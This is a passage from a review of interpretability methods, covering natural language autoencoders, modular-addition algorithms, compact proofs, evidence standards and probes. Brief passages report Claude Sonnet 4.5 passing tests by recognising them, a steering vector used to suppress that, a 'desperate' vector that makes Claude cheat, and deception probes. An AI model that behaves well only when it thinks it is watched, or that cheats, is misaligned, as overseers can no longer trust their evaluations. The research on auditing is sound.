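Lek and colleagues also show that a description can add true information without improving the reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must return one vector of length 1. Its expected squared error is 2 whichever vector it returns. The description "the second number is 0" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so the expected error is still 2.

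Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can now use the description to tell which one it came from, so the description is rewarded. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text did not support.

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
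| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Bazzani and Mossing reduced errors more directly by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by producing vague descriptions.

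They also found that more training can make an NLA less useful for auditing. All the scores they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training was replacing information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

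Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's description reveals the cause of a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the wrong option, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had misled Qwen or it would have made the same mistake anyway. Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, an auditor could have a fully accurate description and still be unable to tell from it whether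 the mark caused the mistake.

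## A small network whose algorithm was recovered

None of the methods so far has given a complete account of how a network gets from its input to its output. The best-known attempt is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single, simple task, adding two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

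There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is familiar from clocks, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embeddings of the inputs a and b supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Attention and the MLP then combine them:

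cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0, and the sine is (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, gets −1.

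With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer, and for any single frequency two wrong answers score 0.998. These two answers change with the frequency. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 when k = 14 but −0.99 when k = 35. The network adds up waves of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

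### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Loss in the table is the error that training minimises.

| Evidence | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Waves in the embeddings | Only six frequencies are strong, and later parts use five of them | The inputs are readable as angles |
| Activations along the ten directions that the output weights read | 93 to 98 per cent of the variation follows the sine or cosine of w(a + b) | The sum is readable |
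| Removing those ten directions | Loss rises from almost 0 to 5.27 | The network uses them |
| Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas | Loss rises by 3 per cent and accuracy stays the same | Each neuron has the role that its formula describes |
| Tracking the five frequencies during training | The network depends on them before it can do new sums | The network uses them to generalise |

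The second row is better evidence than an accurate probe, because the directions come from the network's own weights rather than from a classifier the researchers trained. In the third row, the loss is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss.

Training also provides a baseline, because the weights were not concentrated in a few frequencies early on, so the network learned this structure. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes through the data, the loss on new sums hardly changed. Over the same period, however, removing the five frequencies raised the loss on the training sums by more and more, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. The researchers had picked these frequencies by looking at the finished network, so they were bound to matter by the end, but the test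 also showed how early they began to matter.

The claim about organisation rests on the account covering every stage, from embeddings to scores, and on the network still working when formulas replace its parts. No single row supports that claim. The account is weakest in the middle, where Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activity but did not explain how the neurons produce the products of sines and cosines that the algorithm needs.

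The final scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Five waves explain 95 per cent of the variation in them. But any scores that depend only on a + b − c modulo 113 can be written as a sum of such waves, however the network computed them, so the only surprise is that five are enough.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A different algorithm can produce much the same waves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks had ordinary attention, while others always gave both numbers equal attention and so could not use attention to multiply. The researchers call the algorithm above the Clock, and they found that the networks with equal attention used a different one, the Pizza.

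The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite, and doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases. For 10 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.18, −0.18), at 225 degrees. Twice that is 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

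The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and this weakens the score:

| Sum | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint is exactly at the centre for both 10 + 4 and 9 + 3, so the Pizza cannot distinguish these sums. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

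This let Zhong and colleagues tell the procedures apart. In the equal-attention network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

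Much of the evidence for the Clock would probably look the same in a Pizza network, since both place numbers on circles and depend on a few frequencies. A formula can also fit the outputs very well and still describe the wrong procedure. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted both formulas to all the scores of a complete Pizza network, and the Clock formula fitted better (R² = 0.98 against 0.86). They traced this to weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which boost the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle.

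### How neurons double an angle

Yip and colleagues also explained the middle step, at least for Pizza networks. Earlier work had established what the MLP does by running it on every input, but they argue that this gives no understanding of how the MLP works.

In their account, each neuron receives a wave that depends on half the angle of the sum, shifted by an amount φ that differs between neurons. After ReLU removes its negative half, the wave contains a component at twice the original frequency. The neuron's output weights are shifted by 2φ. If the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons cancels everything except the doubled wave. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral over all shifts from −π to π:

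∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

A real network approximates the area under this curve with one rectangle per neuron. If this account is right, each output shift should be twice the input shift, and this was almost exactly true (R² > 0.99). The approximation was off by only 3 to 5 per cent.

The explanation does not cover every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different starting values. In 100 of them, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the explanation requires. In those 100, the errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

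### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, doubt that trained networks use the Clock at all. The MLP's inputs for one frequency should form a circle if the network adds the angles before the MLP, and fill a disc if it only averages the positions. The researchers found a disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. Across hundreds of networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with equal attention.

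They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But all their networks added modulo 59, so they did not test the original modulo-113 network. Zhong and colleagues had also measured a clear difference between the outputs of their two networks, and a shared first step does not explain that difference by itself.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more general description that covers both procedures, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no suitable divisors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates close together on its circle, and a few frequencies together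 leave only one. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this in all the designs they tested.

On this description, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. This description is useful for predicting how many frequencies a new network will learn, but predicting that a single Pizza circle will fail on 10 + 4 requires the more detailed one. The task doesn't determine the details, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that sufficiently wide networks can add correctly with neurons shaped like either square waves or cosines.

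### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove that a network is accurate. They study small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. According to their explanation, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

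Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs proves its accuracy without any explanation. An explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Attention takes a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on mixtures of those inputs. The proof therefore only has to check the simpler inputs. An even shorter proof groups all numbers well below the largest, since they get little attention, and checks only the worst case in each group. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

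| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Wherever the explanation leaves something unexplained, the proof must assume the worst case, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Both columns matter because running the network on every input gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding.

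Understanding the network better can improve the guarantee without making the proof longer. The last proof relies on some components hardly varying with one of their inputs. If the proof doesn't use this property, the guarantee falls to 34.9 per cent. The guarantees also tended to be stronger for networks that the explanation described more accurately.

An explanation can be correct even if the guarantee is weak. The proof must allow for the small errors in every approximation adding up, although in practice they may largely cancel. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with modular addition. Without running the network on every input, they could prove only that the MLP's error was at most 48 to 70 per cent, which is at least about ten times the actual error.

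### Larger models

Researchers have not met this standard in any language model. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is having to write the proofs by hand.

Even very small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), comes with a similar test. An explanation should let someone estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by trying random inputs. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a few steps, where random testing would have taken tens of thousands of inputs. But the largest network they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they failed to understand one with 432.

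How hard a network is to explain depends on more than its size. Nanda and colleagues' network has over 200,000 parameters, but hundreds of its neurons do nearly the same thing at one of five frequencies, so a few formulas cover most of them. In the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers could describe 5 of the 16 neurons this way but could not simplify the dense connections of most of the others.

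Language models also represent numbers with waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three models arrange numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and that a helix for a + b appears before they give the answer. The paper takes this as compelling evidence for the Clock. But the Pizza also ends with the sum on a circle, so the helix does not show which algorithm the models use. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar number representations can differ fundamentally in the structure they have learned to use.

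Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B seems to add months as ordinary numbers, even though it represents them as a circle. To find the month six months after August, it seems to add 6 and 8, get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Someone who saw only the circle might wrongly infer that the model finds the answer by moving around it.

To test this, they moved part of the activation from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, and they suggest this is because questions about months never need the hundreds digit. Moving the same part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce February. An algorithm that only moved around the circle of months would not produce 14. The waves had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12, and 28 neurons in layer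 18 did much of the addition.

These experiments support claims about use and role for only one step. Changing the waves directly required ten times their normal strength, so other parts of the model probably also represent the sum. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) cites a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm.

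The explanation also can't yet predict how often Llama will be right. Llama answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly when the interval was at most a year. When it was wrong, it had often added correctly. For example, it failed to name the month twenty months after October, but moving its activation into an addition problem produced the right sum, 30. The sum was correct in 63 per cent of such tests on questions Llama had got wrong. Many of the errors therefore seem to arise when Llama converts the sum into a month, and Feucht and colleagues have not worked out how it does that.

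## What the cases share and what justified understanding requires

Each of the nine methods works, but its result also fits at least one explanation of the network other than the one its users hope for. The table compares the methods. Its third column uses the four claims from the first section: that information is readable, that the model uses it, that it plays a particular role, and that the roles fit together in a particular way.

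| Case | What worked | Claims it supports | Rival account that survives | Control that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello probe | Reading and editing the board | Readable and used, with some evidence of role | The network often finds legal moves by a simpler rule | Positions where the board and the simpler rule allow different moves |
| Deception probe | Separating deceptive from honest text in many tests | Readable, under a doubtful name | The probe reads falsehood, role-play or disobedience | The same false sentence for a listener who will believe it and one who knows it is a joke |
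| Steering vector (emotions) | Changing Claude's choices | Used | The vector stands for a situation, such as having no options left | Texts with the emotion but not the situation, and the reverse |
| SAE feature | Predicting from a label where the feature is active | Readable | The feature reflects patterns in the input, or luck in a large dictionary | Features absent from random networks, amplified to test their labels |
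| Edited or patched fact | Changing the model's answer | None without further tests | The change acts through a normally silent pathway | Patching the whole component, and repeating the search on random weights |
| Matched algorithm | Predicting the effect of swapped values | Organisation, if the map is simple enough | The map does the computing | New kinds of input, and the same search on an untrained network |
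| Attribution graph | Turning "Austin" into "Sacramento" | Used, with some evidence of role | Haiku relies mostly on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin | Suppressing "Dallas" while holding "Texas" steady |
| Natural language autoencoder | Rebuilding activations from text | Readable, for the gist | Individual claims are false, or belong to a private code | Editing one claim at a time, with a separately trained reconstructor |
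| Modular addition | Replacing neurons with formulas | All four, with a gap in the MLP | The network averages positions instead of adding angles | Whether scores fall for numbers on opposite sides of the circle |

Researchers cannot measure understanding directly, so they measure accuracy, reconstruction or a change in output. These stand-ins are least reliable when training optimises them, because training finds the easiest way to improve the score. This produced the transcoder's shortcut, the verbaliser's private code and the maps that carried out the algorithm themselves. The ten directions in the modular addition network avoid this problem because finding them required no extra training.

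Different objects often pass the same test. Many vectors make a text more formal, SAEs with partly random directions get good label scores, and the Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles. Such a test can still rule out candidates that fail it, but passing it doesn't show that a candidate is the only one that can.

The names researchers choose tend to go beyond the evidence. In *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers and compared what each method could establish with the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method had shown. The count depends on how strictly one reads these verbs, and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable results.

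Williams and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which can mean something inside the network (the vehicle) or the thing in the world that it stands for (the content). An experiment can establish a lot about the vehicle without settling its content. For example, adding the "desperate" vector makes Claude cheat more often, but this result doesn't show whether the vector stands for desperation or for having run out of options.

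The cases differ in how much of the truth is known. Anyone can work out the correct Othello board or the correct sum, but these facts describe the task rather than how the network performs it. Researchers knew the network's own steps or parts in only a few experiments, such as those using networks trained to follow a given formula. For deception, they have neither an agreed definition nor a known mechanism.

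The cases also differ in how independent the check is from the explanation. The two halves of a natural language autoencoder learn together, so they can share an error. In the Dallas experiment, Haiku's answer could have contradicted the graph. Compact proofs provide the most independent check, since their guarantees hold even if the explanation is wrong.

### Proposed standards of evidence

The four claims come from principles proposed by Hu and colleagues, who also advise researchers to treat a meaningful neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis about the level at which the network works, then check what persists across a new training run, task or model. The prefrontal cortex shows why this is needed, because neuroscientists could still decode a task's variables from the combined activity of many neurons after leaving out the individually selective ones.

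For SAE features, this advice favours claims about the region that survives retraining over claims about single directions. It doesn't replace the comparison with an untrained network. Hu and colleagues ask how far a result depends on the measurement method, but researchers still have to find the control that would reveal that dependence.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions would reveal it, and which alternatives those interventions cannot distinguish. For example, two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, so someone who can only look at them and weigh them has to treat them as equivalent until a magnet is available.

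For a vector v that makes text more formal, the quantity is the average change in a formality rating, over a stated set of prompts, when researchers add αv at one layer. As the section on steering explained, many other vectors would change that rating by the same amount. Measuring more ratings helps little, since even ten ratings with independent gradients would leave 4,086 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B undetermined. Researchers should therefore claim only that adding v makes the text more formal.

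Joshi and colleagues don't always require a unique answer. Finding a group of directions that together carry a concept may be enough for steering, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from the others.

They are stricter about single cases. A vector that makes refusals more common on average might not have changed the model's answer to one particular harmful request. They consider most claims about what would have happened in such a case unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one activation, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder, because later components sometimes compensate for a change, as Hu and colleagues note for attention heads.

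*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as statistical estimates. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far two answers differ. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

over all the questions q. If several explanations share the lowest error, the evidence doesn't identify any one of them, and the researcher should report the whole set.

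For the network that adds a, b and c, the algorithms (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) both have an error of 0 if every question asks for the output on an ordinary input. Swaps like the earlier one, in which the network output 12, can distinguish them. If the swapped part holds a + b, the predicted output is 12, and if it holds b + c, the predicted output is 8. D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so if half the questions are swaps and the b + c explanation gets all of them wrong, its error is 0.5. But if the class allows any reversible map between network and algorithm, both algorithms can again have an error of 0.

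Asking more questions and narrowing the class of explanations solve different problems. When two units do the same job, only questions about both at once will reveal it. When explanations fit because they are too flexible, the researcher has to restrict them and should report the restriction as an assumption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that nothing in its framework stops someone from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. Its basic test, however, needs few random copies. If a trained network does better than all of 20 random copies, the calculation from the first section gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

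If several explanations fit the evidence, researchers can choose among them as scientists choose among theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with two groups whose explanations of what appeared to be the same model contradict each other. They list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, such as accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

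hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity.

This criterion exposes a weakness of natural language autoencoders. One false description of the three-unit network was "The input is 3, and the output depends on unit 1". Suppose the second half takes 30 bits to state. If the data consist only of the activation, deleting that half leaves the accuracy unchanged and raises hv by 30, so the description is easy to vary. The correct version, which names unit 3, is just as easy to vary. To be worth its length, a claim about unit 3 must also predict something else, such as whether the output changes when someone sets a unit to 0. If each result would otherwise be a coin toss, each correct prediction saves one bit. The false claim is never worth including, but the true one is after more than 30 correct predictions.

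These virtues don't always settle the choice. When two units are redundant, an explanation using one is exactly as simple and accurate as an explanation using the other. Accuracy can even favour the wrong explanation, as when the Clock formula fitted a Pizza network's scores better than the Pizza formula did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate four kinds of method, and consider compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. They give none of the four a good rating for unification, which means explaining many behaviours with the same parts.

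Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article *el*. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Only texts that mention doctors who are not men, or men who are not doctors, can show which it responds to.

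The two 2025 deception probes have already undergone such a test. The claim that they detect attempts to mislead was falsifiable, and their high scores for sarcasm showed that it was false. Lee and colleagues rate probing as reproducible, but this depends on whether the training is repeated with the same instructions or with reworded ones. They also rate SAEs, attention maps and concept bottlenecks, which route a model's predictions through named concepts. None of the four families meets all three criteria.

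### Information without control

Researchers who can read what a model knows might hope to correct it when it fails to act on that knowledge. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this with 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the hazardous cases (45 per cent), but a linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

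They then intervened to make the model flag the hazards it had missed. They also tested Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can set by hand.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
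| Qwen, steering vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first row shows the best result with hazard concepts, which came from switching them off, though their names suggest that switching them on should help. Random concepts did about as well. For Qwen, the researchers made the steering vector by subtracting the mean activation on missed hazards from the mean on detected ones. At high strength it helped but left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected.

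Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it. They put the gap at 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards detected (45.1 per cent) from the AUROC (98.2 per cent), which is a different quantity. The gap also depends on how they scored the answers. A program searched Qwen's answers for urgent keywords and could miss advice in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. With a better program, Qwen's score rose to 73 per cent, or 105 hazards. If the better program is right, at least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed needed no correction.

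It is also unclear what the probe detects. One doctor wrote 132 of the hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83. Recognising the source cannot fully explain the probe's performance, because even if all its ranking errors were among the doctor's cases, its AUROC on those cases would be about 0.93.

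It is harder to rule out that the probe only detects words typical of hazardous cases. Its lowest score at any layer was 0.954, at layer 3, so most of the signal was available close to the input. A probe on an untrained copy of Qwen, or on word counts, might do nearly as well. If so, the probe's scores would not show that Qwen had classified the cases as hazardous.

The failed interventions are also inconclusive. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, so it was hardly sparse. Steering with it changed nothing even at double strength, but the edit may just have been too weak.

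The stronger vector did better, and its direction seems to matter, since a random vector at half that strength corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections. But both columns of the table count only hazardous cases, so a vector that made Qwen call every case urgent would get a perfect score. A fair test also has to count false alarms on harmless cases.

One of Basu and colleagues' suggestions is to use the probe without steering, as a separate alarm that flags cases for a person to review. A hospital could use the alarm without knowing whether Qwen understands hazards, provided that the alarm worked on new patients.

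### Measuring progress by use

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has adopted a similar attitude to interpretability as a whole. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting this vector seemed to stop the model from treating its situation as a test, and the researchers could then resume testing. Nanda thinks that years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this.

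Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and he thinks they learned less from trying to improve reconstruction, which taught them little, than from trying SAEs on specific tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simple probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Nanda now recommends choosing tasks that track a larger goal and can be tested on today's models, and using them to check whether a discovery is true and useful.

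Still, even a task chosen for its usefulness can require a claim about what a vector represents, as the Sonnet example does. If the model misbehaves more often after researchers subtract the vector, it may be behaving as it would in real use, or the vector may also have contained something that makes the model careful. Researchers could check by subtracting the same vector in conversations that the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour also rises there, subtracting the vector does more than remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

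Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. In a comment on the post, Gao says this is a personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. Someone who doesn't know why the fix worked can't tell when it will fail. Future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

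Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, but sees steady progress on weaker ones. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 names Mary in the sentences about Mary and John. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it showed this in new models it had trained to be easier to interpret, so we can't infer much from the comparison about how hard existing models are to explain.

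One respondent to Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because models contain far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since each answer assumes that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it. The respondent adds that if Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than those of other methods, the goal is no longer very different from the pragmatic one. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers want a description of a huge model to be both highly detailed and short enough to grasp.

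*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, criticizes the pragmatic approach more sharply. Interpretability can aim to teach us something about the model or to improve a chosen measure, and yogesh expects the second aim to crowd out the first. Methods that use a model's internals require more resources, but people judge them against simpler methods that don't use internals. Research then survives by beating those simpler methods rather than by leading to understanding. As an example, yogesh argues that natural language autoencoders may fail at both aims. This is too harsh on their usefulness, because auditing agents with one discovered a model's hidden motive more often than agents with other tools.

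Joshi and colleagues object that success on a task is informative about a larger goal only if it rules out other internal accounts that would also succeed on the task but fail at the goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to the pragmatists but adds that a result that looks useful still needs a random baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

The disagreement depends on whether researchers can test a method under the conditions in which people will rely on it. A hospital can check an alarm on its own patients and keep checking, so it may not need to know how the alarm works. Jayabahu's two probes, which were equally accurate on honest trials, show what can go wrong without such a check. Nobody can run this check on AI systems that don't exist yet, so a reason to expect the method to keep working matters much more for them. Barez and colleagues list the reliability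 of tasks that stand in for the real conditions among the field's open problems.

### How much truth understanding needs

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan asks whether scientists give up understanding when they use opaque neural networks. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than ignorance of the network's inner details. If a network predicts a disease from photographs, for example, doctors need evidence that the properties it relies on are really connected with the disease.

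Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty concerns using a network to understand something else. In most of the nine cases, researchers want to understand the network itself, but they also rely on a model of it, such as a transcoder or an algorithm, and Sullivan's idea can be applied to that model too. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) explains Sullivan's view that machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could happen, until scientists reduce link uncertainty. By the same reasoning, an attribution graph alone describes how Haiku could have reached "Austin". Replacing Texas with California in Haiku strengthens the link for one step but not for the others.

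It is less clear that a strong link is enough. The doctors might learn which properties of a photograph indicate the disease without learning how the network combines them. That may be enough to understand something about the disease, but it doesn't explain why the network gave a particular patient a high score.

An explanation may not have to be accurate. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine learning models to the highly idealised toy models of other sciences, which can be informative despite having little in common with what they describe. Will Fleisher defends explanations of AI systems on similar grounds in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). A simpler system that approximates an opaque one misrepresents how it works, but many good scientific models also misrepresent what they describe. On this view, a transcoder could give real understanding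 of Haiku even if some of its steps are false.

The comparison is weakest where researchers don't know which parts of an explanation are false. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows what the calculation leaves out and that it will work for a dropped hammer but not for a feather. The broad description of modular addition, which treats the Clock and the Pizza as one algorithm, is an idealisation of this kind because researchers know which details it omits. An error node in an attribution graph shows how much the transcoder missed on one prompt, but researchers can't tell from it what was missed or on which prompts the omission would change the answer.
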